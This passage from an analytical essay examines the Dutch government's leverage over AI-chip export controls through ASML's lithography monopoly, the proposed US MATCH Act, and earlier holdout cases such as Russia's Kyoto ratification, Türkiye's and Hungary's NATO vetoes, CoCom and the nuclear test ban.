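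A related provision, the *de minimis* rule, depends only on how much American content a foreign product contains. The usual threshold is 25 per cent. Van der Lugt recounts that Washington lowered it to zero for some of ASML's older machines in October 2023, four months after the Dutch government had decided to restrict only the more advanced ones. ASML can therefore escape American jurisdiction over those older machines only by removing all their American content.

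ASML has good reason to take the threat seriously. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk from that bill at up to $9 billion, about 23 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue. Losing the parts from San Diego would endanger nearly all of its machine sales. By Clayton and colleagues' test, ASML would comply with a demand much costlier than this one.

Washington can also choose whether to press ASML or the Dutch government. In another paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a hegemon gains from coercing firms directly when its demand costs a firm little relative to the hegemon's benefit. Coercing the government gives up some of this advantage but can reach firms the hegemon has little leverage over. ASML depends on American parts, so Washington can press it directly. Washington would have to go through the Dutch government to stop a small Dutch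 supplier that uses no American technology.

The rule is harder to enforce without allied help. US officials cannot search a Dutch factory on their own authority, and Dutch customs officers are best placed to see what leaves the country. European governments could also retaliate. Van der Lugt wants the EU to consider using its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it answer economic pressure with trade measures. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that five other EU countries, including Germany, backed Dutch opposition to the American bill on 30 November 2026.

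American leverage will also shrink if ASML replaces its American parts. The company already complains that US licences for foreign nationals to work with controlled American items have become harder to get, which gives it a reason to use fewer of them. But it considers second suppliers for many EUV parts economically impractical, and developing a new light source would presumably take years. For now, American controls on new EUV machines could probably work even if the Dutch government objected, so the Dutch veto is weaker than one would expect from ASML's monopoly.

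The harshest version of the threat is less believable, because if the United States cut ASML off from San Diego, it would also halt deliveries to the factories that make chips for American companies. As in the earlier bargaining example with three states, a state can end up worse off if its threat would be damaging to carry out. Fines and refused licences for particular sales would do the United States much less harm. China could still retaliate against either country, for instance by restricting mineral exports.

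### Stocks, older machines and servicing

China has a near-monopoly on germanium, and the Stimson Center notes that Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Taiwan still kept its dominance in advanced chips. This could be because Taiwan had stockpiles, bought germanium through other countries or needed little of it, none of which would appear in a table of market shares.

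Machines that a buyer already owns work like a stockpile, because they would keep running after a ban on new sales. Tom's Hardware reports that China bought 41 per cent of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025. (IO+ gave 33 per cent as China's share of ASML's total sales in 2025, but that share, which includes servicing, was 29.1 per cent.) Chinese factories can use the machines they already have to make some advanced chips.

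However, the machines need maintenance. About a quarter of ASML's sales in 2025, €8.2 billion, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. ASML says engineers with the necessary skills are scarce and usually cannot be hired from other industries. A government that can stop the servicing therefore has leverage over machines sold years earlier. Each machine China buys makes it less vulnerable to a ban on sales but more vulnerable to a ban on servicing. ASML expects that some customers may do more of the work themselves or hire other companies, which would limit that leverage.

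A better measure than market share would be the gap between how long a buyer needs to replace a supplier and how long it can manage without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new source of lithography machines would take eight years to develop and existing machines could maintain production for five. The buyer then faces three years of losses. If the supplier can also stop servicing the machines, and production lasts only one year without servicing, the buyer faces seven years of losses, although the supplier's market share is 100 per cent in both cases.

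### Paying others to build substitutes

A state that uses its veto gives the targets a reason to end their dependence on it. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls by increasing research and development at home. Western firms mostly reported complying with US demands to sell less to China. Research spending does not guarantee a working substitute, but partial success would be enough if an alternative with a tenth of the market can blunt coercion.

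In their model, a hegemon can therefore gain by committing to demand less, for example by accepting the rules of an international organisation. Other countries then have less reason to build alternatives, so the hegemon keeps more of its power. The same reasoning applies to a chokepoint state inside a coalition. If the Netherlands asked for a large concession at every review of the rules, its partners would have good reason to subsidise a competitor to ASML, and that competitor would reduce the Dutch share of the surplus even if it sold little. A binding promise of stable terms could be worth more to the Dutch over time than the concessions they would forgo.

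The argument is weaker for a state that expects to bargain only once. Japan's effort to become less dependent on Chinese rare earth minerals has taken 15 years. A coalition that needs lithography machines within three years cannot credibly threaten to wait that long for another source, so the prospect of a substitute would do little to reduce what the Netherlands could demand for joining.

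## What indispensable states obtained in earlier agreements

Governments have held vetoes over international agreements before, and some received trade terms, weapons or aid around the time they consented. Reluctant states approved the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and Sweden's entry into NATO only after long delays, during which others made concessions. American aid helped a Cold War system of export controls start quickly. A treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force after 30 years because nobody has persuaded a few of the required states to ratify it.

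### How Russia gained a veto over the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Under Article 25, it could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. According to official figures from the UNFCCC, the protocol's parent UN climate convention, the United States produced 36.1 per cent of those emissions, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4 and Australia 2.1.

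| Countries that refuse | Share of the rest | Share the rest can spare | States that could then block the protocol alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | None |
| United States | 63.9% | 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |

At first no country could veto the Kyoto Protocol alone, not even the United States. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries' share of emissions exceeded the threshold for entry into force by only 8.9 percentage points, and Russia's share was almost twice that. Russia became indispensable without any change in its own emissions, because the United States was no longer there to make up for its absence. Taiwan would gain leverage in the same way if a coalition lost South Korea as a substitute.

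Japan fell less than half a percentage point short of a veto over the Kyoto Protocol. Australia's refusal on 5 June 2002 would have given it one, but CORDIS's *Australia rejects Kyoto Protocol* notes that Japan had ratified the day before. Germany had ratified with the rest of the EU on 31 May.

Japan had bargained a year earlier, in Bonn, for more credit for the carbon its forests absorb, which would let it cut its emissions by less. Beattie (2001) reported in the *Financial Times* that Japan had been offered a 3 per cent concession on its target. According to C2ES's *Beyond Bonn*, the Europeans retreated from earlier positions largely because of concerns from Japan, Australia and Canada. None of those three could block the protocol alone, but together they had 13.9 per cent, well above the 8.9 that the others could spare. Friends of the Earth International complained at the time, in *No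 change*, that the three were making their demands "in concert". States without individual vetoes can evidently get concessions if they might refuse as a group.

### Forest credits, gas prices and two years of delay

Russia wanted larger forest credits too. At the next conference, in Marrakesh, UNFCCC's draft decision of 9 November 2001, *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), capped them at 25 million tonnes of carbon a year. Another UNFCCC version, dated the next day, set the cap at 33 million. Both versions describe their caps as correcting an error in an earlier text, so a reader of the documents alone might not recognise the change as a concession.

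The credits may have been meant to secure Russia's ratification, but Russia did not ratify for three years. Its prime minister said in September 2002 that ratification would come very soon, but a year later President Vladimir Putin said the government was still studying the question. Waiting improved Russia's position. In June 2002 the industrialised countries that had ratified had 35.8 per cent of emissions, and BuildingGreen calculated that Russia would bring the total only to 53.2. By July 2003 almost everyone else had joined, the total was about 44 per cent, and Russia's ratification alone could bring the protocol into force.

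The American withdrawal had also made the protocol less attractive to Russia. Russian emissions had fallen by about 30 per cent since 1990 as Soviet industries collapsed, which left Russia with spare emission rights to sell. The United States would have been a major buyer. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) cites estimates from 2001 that Russia could earn $4 billion to $35 billion a year from selling these rights. An estimate from 2004 was $150 million to $2 billion. The withdrawal therefore increased Russia's power to refuse and reduced what it would lose by doing so. Ratification would still have cost Russia little, since most economists expected its emissions to stay below the limit, so almost anything it received for joining was a net gain.

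Russia also wanted the EU's support for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU had been demanding that Russia first raise its low domestic gas prices to world levels. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004) published a proposal to trade an easier WTO deal for ratification. Russia would raise its gas prices by about 20 per cent a year for five or six years, to 2.5 to 3 times their starting level. The proposal described the deal as a substantial European concession even with an increase that large.

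The EU settled for less a month later. Energy prices for Russian industry would roughly double by 2010. *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), a summary of the deal in English, calls this increase "in line with Russia's own energy strategy", so Russia had promised little beyond what it already planned. Putin said at the same summit that he would speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it in November, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005.

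The evidence linking the WTO deal to Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol is fairly good, because some of it predates the deal. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya's *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol* quotes the EU commissioner Günter Verheugen, who told a German parliamentary committee in January 2004 that Russia wanted a "political package" of the two issues. An economist at the American group Environmental Defense told Henry and Sundstrom that the group had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU dropped its demand on gas prices. Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* reported that Putin denied the two were linked, but also that he said the EU had "met us halfway" and that this could only help.

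openDemocracy's *Climate policy according to Gazprom* instead treats the forest credits as the decisive concession and the WTO trade as speculation. The timing counts against this, because Russia already had the credits in 2001 and kept waiting. Henry and Sundstrom give weight to another motive as well, Putin's wish for Russia to look like a good partner to Europe. The WTO deal probably affected when Russia ratified. Whether Russia would have refused without it is much harder to say.

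The Russian case also shows a government using domestic opposition that did not really constrain it. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, publicly attacked the protocol for years and compared it to Auschwitz. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think this hostility was very likely part of a strategy to win concessions. Putin could in practice decide alone, and once he had decided, the lower house of parliament approved the protocol by 334 votes to 73. A foreign negotiator who treated the opposition in Moscow as a real constraint would have conceded more than necessary.

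Like Russia, the EU could have stopped the protocol. Its 15 members at the time ratified together and had 24.2 per cent between them, more than Russia. The Shapley value would give two indispensable parties equal shares, yet the EU made concessions to Russia. The EU had made clear that it wanted the protocol in any case, so nobody had to offer it anything in return for its consent.

### Fighter jets and Sweden's entry into NATO

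NATO admits a new country only if every existing member ratifies its accession. Sweden and Finland applied in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Türkiye and Hungary held up both applications. Finland joined in April 2023, while Sweden had to wait longer. Türkiye and Hungary's power to block came entirely from the ratification rule, not from control of a scarce input, which the Dutch government has.

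Türkiye wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish militants and the United States to sell it 40 new F-16 fighter jets and kits to modernise its older ones. The Associated Press's *Turkey formally ratifies Sweden's NATO membership* reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also urged Canada and other allies to lift arms embargoes. Erdoğan said in July 2023 that he would send Sweden's NATO accession to parliament, but parliament did not approve it until January 2024.

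The American government told Congress of its plan to sell the jets hours after receiving Türkiye's signed ratification. Meduza's *Biden administration approves sale of F-16s to Turkey* (2024) values the package at $23 billion. Türkiye would pay that amount, so it greatly overstates the concession, which was permission to buy. The benefit to Türkiye was the advantage of buying these jets at that price over its next best option, which nobody outside the government can easily estimate.

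Any state that gains from an agreement can compensate a holdout, and the United States was better placed than Sweden, the applicant, to provide the jets. American officials had said beforehand that they expected to move quickly after ratification, and the exchange took place within a day. This timing also dealt with a problem of trust. Türkiye could have taken the jets and asked for more if Washington had approved the sale first, and it would have had nothing left to withhold if it had ratified months earlier.

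Erdoğan's party gave a competing explanation, saying that Sweden's stronger action against Kurdish militants was a key factor, according to Portfolio's *Türkiye’s Erdoğan signs off on Sweden’s NATO bid* (2024). Türkiye had asked for both this action and the purchase, so both may have mattered. The party also had an obvious reason to tell voters about a success against militants instead of a purchase.

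Hungary was the last to ratify, although its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had promised it would not be. On 23 February 2024 Orbán announced that Hungary would buy four Swedish Gripen fighters, and on 26 February parliament approved Sweden's accession by 188 votes to 6. By then the two applications had taken almost two years. DW's *Hungary signs deal to buy Swedish fighter jets, says Orban* (2024) notes that Hungary already had 14 Gripens, so it might well have bought more anyway, and the Swedish manufacturer also gained from the sale.

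In the model of sequential signing, the last member to sign gets the best terms. Hungary signed last and seems to have got much less than Türkiye. This is weak evidence against the model, since the two governments wanted different things from different countries, but it suggests that a state without large demands gains little by signing last.

### Unanimity and American aid in CoCom

The closest precedent for controls on AI chips is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan used it to limit what they sold to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It eventually had 17 members. CoCom was an informal understanding, not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it. Its members met in secret and had to decide unanimously (Bown 2023).

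All members had to agree to add a product to the common list, so an ally that wanted to keep selling it could refuse. Once the product was on the list, a member needed everyone's permission to sell it to the Soviet bloc. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that this gave each member a veto over exports and that the United States used it most often. An ally therefore had its best chance to ask for something in return before it agreed to list a product. The existing list worked like the standing division of money in Nunnari's experiment.

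Exceptions were also a concession, because they let an ally accept a strict embargo list in principle and still make particular sales. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to allow no exceptions for sales of embargoed goods to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. A state that accepts strict rules in return for flexible exceptions should therefore ask who will decide on the exceptions later.

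Bown reports that the need for unanimity caused no problem at first, because the allies were recovering from the war and depended on American money. In 1949 American economic and military aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion, so an ally that gave up the aid to keep the trade would have lost heavily. In the 1951 Battle Act, Congress explicitly threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate.

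The United States could use the same aid to reward allies for cooperating or punish them by stopping it. This makes it almost impossible to say how much it paid for their cooperation. It also had other reasons to rebuild Europe and would have given much of the money without CoCom. The threat of stopping aid weakened as the aid declined and Western Europe's trade with the East grew. By 1955, that trade was worth more than the aid.

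CoCom lasted for decades after that. SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) attributes this to outside conditions rather than the committee's design. The members agreed that the Soviet Union was the main threat, and the United States still accounted for nearly 40 per cent of world output in 1960. If this is right, a coalition on AI chips could copy CoCom's small membership and unanimity rule and still not get the same cooperation. The Netherlands does not depend on American aid, although Washington can now use the foreign direct product rule as leverage instead.

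Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more doubtful about what CoCom achieved. They argue that the controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still got key technologies. Each addition to a control list places a new demand on members, and an ally that enforces the rules loosely recovers part of what it gave up without asking for compensation.

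### The test ban's list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and will take effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that these were the members of the negotiating conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Each of the 44 has a veto, because no other country can make up for a missing one as it could under Kyoto's formula.

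According to a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 178 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, including 35 of the 44 that must ratify it before it can enter into force. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025) reports that delegates at a September 2025 conference welcomed a new ratification by Papua New Guinea. Papua New Guinea is not one of the 44, so its ratification did not bring entry into force closer.

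A long list of indispensable states is risky even if each is likely to join. If each has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all ratify is 86 per cent for a list of three but about 10 per cent for a list of 44. Each state on a short list may ask for more, but it is much more likely that all of them will ratify.

States' decisions on the test ban were linked, however. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek its approval, but he ultimately did not, according to the Arms Control Association. Some of the other holdouts tie their ratification to that of the United States, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Russia gave the American failure to ratify as its reason for withdrawing. One state's refusal can thus give several others a reason, or an excuse,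 to refuse.

It is hard to find any concession that holdouts from the nuclear test ban treaty asked for or received. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* records that India objected in 1996 to the entry-into-force rule itself, which it considered unprecedented. A nuclear-armed state would probably want a rival to change its weapons policy in return for giving up tests, and the EU could not offer that the way it offered Russia easier trade terms. Holdouts also benefit from others' restraint without joining. The United States, for example, had stopped full-scale tests in 1992, before the treaty existed.

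Kyoto's formula allowed the protocol to take effect without the United States, which had more than a third of the relevant emissions, but the protocol then did not limit American emissions. The test ban cannot take effect until every state on its list, including North Korea, has ratified it, so it would then bind all of them. Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice between a formula and a list when writing its entry-into-force rule. A formula reduces what each state can demand, but the agreement may then start without some of the states that matter most.

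### Concessions that might have come anyway

A state that receives a concession around the time it signs an agreement may not have signed because of it. Hungary's jets are the weakest evidence of a trade, because a country that already flies Gripens has ordinary reasons to buy more. Türkiye's jets are the strongest, because the request, the expected American response and the exchange were all public and happened in the order expected of a trade. The Russian case is somewhere in between, because participants described a trade before and after the deal, but European leaders might have helped Russia join the WTO for other reasons.

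Official statements are not conclusive evidence of what a state obtained for its consent. A government that traded its consent for concessions may deny the deal to protect its reputation, as Putin perhaps did, while an intermediary may exaggerate a deal it helped arrange. CoCom met in secret, so even the requests are hard to trace.

Famous holdouts also make vetoes seem to produce concessions more often than they do. When Hungary voted, 29 of NATO's 31 members had approved Sweden's accession without a comparable delay, although each had the same veto as Türkiye. Most of them presumably wanted Sweden in the alliance and had nothing to gain by waiting. For a chip coalition, the Dutch government's own interest in the controls therefore matters at least as much as ASML's monopoly. If the Netherlands wanted the controls as much as the EU wanted the Kyoto Protocol, it would have a hard time getting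 concessions in return for adopting them.

The record also omits failures. In Miceli and Segerson's model, an organiser who expects the last suppliers to demand too much never approaches the first. Diplomats in that position might write a weaker agreement that does not need the difficult state, or never call a meeting. The agreement they gave up on would leave no treaty text, list of demands or ratification date to study.

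## The Netherlands and controls on ASML, 2018 to 2026

The Netherlands and the United States have bargained over ASML's sales to China since 2018. Each completed round ended in a Dutch decision about particular machines, so outsiders can see what the Dutch government gave up and when, even though the two governments kept most of their offers private.

### The licence that lapsed

Washington's first request was to stop a sale of EUV machines to China, for which the Dutch government had approved an export licence in 2018. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials initially looked for a way to block the sale under US law, but the machine's American content was below the usual 25 per cent threshold, so they had to persuade the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the White House later gave Rutte an intelligence report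 on what could happen if China got the technology. The licence expired in mid-2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

The Dutch veto was probably at its strongest in this round, because Washington had no ready way around it. Yet there is no public sign that the Dutch government asked for anything in return, perhaps because it shared the American concern. It also gave up little, since ASML could make only a few EUV machines a year and had other buyers for them. The government avoided openly refusing China by letting the licence lapse, and it kept the power to approve a sale later. It has not used that power. Stanciuc wrote in November 2026 that ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China.

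### An understanding without a text

In October 2022 the United States restricted what American companies could sell to China's advanced chip factories. Those factories could still buy ASML's immersion machines, the most capable kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, which print finer patterns by using a layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer. Washington wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar limits.

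The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish it. Shortly beforehand, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had said that the Netherlands would not simply accept whatever the Americans proposed. The Dutch rules that followed in September were narrower than Washington's. They required a licence for the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, but not for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. They did not name China, and they let officials judge each application separately.

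Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for lithography, cleaning, deposition and etching. They did not name China either, but exporters could use a simpler procedure for sales to 42 friendly countries. Japan's controls mattered to the Dutch because Nikon, which also makes immersion machines, could otherwise have taken some of ASML's orders. Both governments avoided much of this risk by acting at about the same time.

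The Hague got a shorter list of restricted machines and a delay that let ASML keep shipping newly restricted models under licence until the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023 and 41 per cent in 2024. ASML was also filling Chinese orders it had been unable to meet in earlier years, and the older immersion models were still outside the Dutch rules, so the delay does not explain all of the increase.

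Washington sought further restrictions after the understanding was reached. In October 2023 the United States claimed jurisdiction over ASML's sales of the two older models to advanced Chinese factories. In January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two newer models, shortly before shipments under it were due to end. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for some of those shipments to stop. An unpublished agreement is easy to reach because each government can describe it differently at home, but it left the Dutch with no text to point to when Washington made new requests.

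### Exemptions as payment

Under the American rule of October 2023, ASML did not need an American licence to export a machine from an allied country that had put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore remove the two older models from American jurisdiction by restricting them itself, which it did in September 2024. The main effect was that ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences. The company said it expected no effect on its financial forecasts.

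In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and many other countries. The exemption did not cover South Korea or Taiwan. The next month the Dutch government announced that it would also require licences for some machines that measure and inspect chips, starting in April 2025.

An exemption of this kind is an unusual concession because the United States gives up almost nothing by granting it. It has value only because Washington has made, or could make, a rule that would otherwise apply. The exempted country is better off than it would be under the rule, but no better off than before the rule was made or threatened. Control over its own licences was still valuable to the Dutch government, because Dutch officials have more reason than American ones to weigh ASML's interests and relations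 with China.

According to one report, the United States also made its support for Ukraine part of its talks with the Dutch over ASML. If so, the Dutch had much more to lose than the company's sales, since a Russian victory would threaten the security of all of Europe. But the United States had its own reasons to support Ukraine, and withdrawing that support over chipmaking machines would have hurt many allies that had no part in the dispute. An American official who mentioned Ukraine might also have been appealing to allied solidarity rather than making a threat. As with American aid in the CoCom era, it is hard to say how much this support influenced the Dutch.

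### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. Its supporters mainly argue that American controls accomplish little if Chinese chipmakers can buy similar equipment from an ally. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, describes the bill as closing this gap. American toolmakers also have a commercial interest in the bill, because they lose business to foreign competitors when only American rules are strict.

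The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) have the same basic design. American officials would list the equipment and factories that need controls, ask allies to adopt those controls by a deadline, and impose American controls on any ally that missed it. The two texts differ in how much pressure they would put on allies.

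| Provision | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Exports to the listed Chinese factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing machines in those factories | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

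The Senate bill covers all immersion machines, including any that Dutch officials might now license. Its definition of servicing includes software updates, training and advice given remotely. It names five Chinese companies whose factories it is meant to cut off, including Huawei and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker.

The deadlines would give the Netherlands less time than it has taken before. Its own rules followed the American rules of October 2022 and October 2023 by almost 11 months each time. The Senate bill would allow five months, or eight with the extension, while the House substitute would allow eight, or ten with the extension. Both would grant the extension only to an ally already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls, so continuing to negotiate would not be enough. Both texts include a warning that China may stockpile equipment in the meantime.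 This fits Rubinstein's model of bargaining, in which the side that loses more from delay gets less, and a deadline is one way for that side to limit the loss.

Under the Senate bill, as in 2024, a country that adopted the controls could have the American ones lifted. But this offer is worth less to the Dutch than the 2024 one. Existing Dutch rules allow officials to grant a licence if they think a sale is safe. The bill would count Dutch rules as matching only if they had the same practical effect as a policy of denial, so Dutch officials would still issue the decisions but could hardly ever decide differently from Washington.

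Under the proposed legislation in Congress, the Commerce Department would also have to reimpose American controls within 60 days of a finding that a participating ally had weakened its own. The House substitute applies this even if the ally keeps its written rules the same but weakens its controls through how it handles licence applications. This addresses lax enforcement, provided American officials can detect it.

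The House substitute lists removing allies' existing licence exemptions as one way to pressure them. If the Dutch government received its exemptions in return for earlier cooperation, Congress would be authorising officials to withdraw them unless the Dutch cooperated further. A state that accepts a revocable exemption should consider the risk of losing it when judging its value.

Some countries would fare better than the Netherlands under the Senate bill, which exempts existing factories in China from its countrywide controls if their owners are headquartered elsewhere. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own such factories. The exemption would also let ASML keep some customers in China, but not the Chinese-owned ones that the bill targets.

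The Senate bill contains a legal test of whether China can replace a machine. Officials would have to determine whether Chinese and other adversary producers can make enough of it to meet 75 per cent of demand in those countries, and whether chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use their version. If not, the machine belongs on the list. A Chinese supplier with half of its home market would therefore not end the controls, although Clayton and colleagues' work suggests that a much smaller alternative can weaken a supplier's leverage. The test does not measure how much damage withholding a machine would do.

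Both texts mention rewards for allies. The Senate bill describes an agreement, "including through the use of positive incentives", as the best way to align controls, and would require officials to brief Congress on such incentives within 90 days. It sets a date for the penalty but provides no money, tariff cuts or other rewards itself, leaving officials to propose them.

### How much of ASML's business is at stake

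Stanciuc, citing Politico, put China at nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, while Quell reported that ASML expected about 20 per cent in 2026. The figures differ partly because the first leaves out servicing. With servicing included, China's share in 2025 was 29.1 per cent. The rest of the difference is the fall ASML expected between 2025 and 2026.

ASML's sales to China probably fell in 2026, but by less than the drop in China's share suggests. In 2025, China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales, or about €9.5 billion. Quell reported that ASML sold a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of demand for AI chips. If every quarter of 2026 had matched that, a 20 per cent share would have been about €9.4 billion. The earlier quarters were smaller, so sales to China were probably lower than that.

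Because China's share of ASML's sales has fallen, the Netherlands would need less compensation for giving up those sales, and Washington can do less damage by cutting them off. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would lower ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s upper estimate is higher, at 23 per cent, but it measures a $9 billion loss against 2025 revenue, while JPMorgan's estimate is for a year in which the rest of ASML's business may be much larger.

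How much the Netherlands can ask for its cooperation depends mostly on how well American controls would work without it. Suppose $9 billion of sales are at risk and, for simplicity, that losing a dollar of sales costs the Netherlands a dollar. If American controls alone would stop all the sales, the Dutch would lose the $9 billion whether or not they adopted the controls, so adopting them would cost nothing extra in sales. If American controls alone would stop only $6 billion, adopting them would cost another $3 billion, and the Dutch could reasonably ask for at least that much. They could also ask for something in return for giving up independent decisions, which is harder to value in dollars.

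### The Dutch refusal

The Netherlands has tried to stop the MATCH Act from passing instead of bargaining over how to comply with it. Quell reported that Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June to lobby against it, the same month he signed the Pax Silica declaration. In November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed", according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). The location may have influenced his statement. China could punish the Netherlands for adopting the controls, so he had good reason to sound firm there, whatever the government expected to do later.

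On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if they became law. He also said that if Congress passed the act, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

Asking Washington for leniency is a weaker position than it sounds, because it concedes that the controls would probably work. A government that meant to defy them could have promised to tell ASML to ignore them, or to use Dutch law to punish compliance. But asking for leniency could be a sensible plan, because the administration has interests that Congress does not have to consider, including other trade talks with Europe. A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the bill as Congress's own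 initiative, according to 葉.

That description could help either side. If the White House does not want the controls, it may look for ways to apply them mildly. If it does want them, it can tell the Dutch that it has no choice, much as a Dutch minister can point to parliament. The wording of the act would affect how much freedom the White House has. The Senate bill leaves officials some room for judgement, because they would impose controls after certifying that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security. The House substitute would require controls after at most 300 days on any ally that had not adopted matching ones.

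The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported on 3 December that the parliament had warned American lawmakers that the act's restrictions could undermine the technological advantage they wanted to protect. ASML has made much the same argument, and the growth of Chinese research after earlier controls offers some support for it. But China was already trying to replace foreign equipment, and continued sales would also help its chipmakers in the meantime.

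### What Europe adds

EU countries decide on export licences themselves, so the EU cannot license ASML's machines if the Dutch government refuses. It can, however, give Washington more to lose by pressuring the Dutch. On 30 November several EU trade ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined their meeting by video. Xinhua reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Šefčovič offered closer coordination with Washington and said there was no leakage from Europe's existing controls, though American officials had alleged in June that there was.

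Germany's support matters more to the Dutch than that of most other EU members because ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss has warned that the American measures would place a disproportionate burden on European companies. Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox, in which veto holders lose by merging, is not much of a danger here because the Netherlands and Germany still have separate licensing powers. Acting through the EU lets them threaten retaliation credibly because its market is so large.

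Whether the EU would carry out such a threat is uncertain. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was preparing for a possible trade confrontation, but the other ministers were cautious in public. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said they were worried and would see what Congress decided. European governments were also bracing for new American tariffs, as 葉 noted, so they had other reasons to avoid a fight. Countries without a large chip industry would bear some of the cost of retaliation and gain little from it.

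The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about eight weeks to vote on whether the foreign measure amounts to coercion. Those two steps alone can take longer than the 150 days in the Senate bill, and the EU must then try to negotiate before it responds. For retaliation to affect the Dutch government's choice, the EU would have to start the process before the deadline, perhaps as soon as the act passed. The House's 240 days would leave more time.

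The act puts the same pressure on Japan, where Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would all face new limits. The Netherlands and Japan both have an interest in resisting, but each also has reason to watch the other. If Japan adopted the controls and the Netherlands refused, American officials could concentrate on ASML, and the Dutch could no longer argue that restricting its sales would merely send Chinese customers to Nikon.

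### The bill in Congress

The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the defence act, which Congress passes every year and presidents seldom veto. In June, Michael Baumgartner, the sponsor of the House substitute, offered it as an addition to the House version of the act. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240-day deadline but required officials to consult allies when drawing up the list of machines, and allowed them to keep some reports to Congress confidential. Confidentiality could make compliance easier for an ally, because American officials would not publicly certify that its government had given in.

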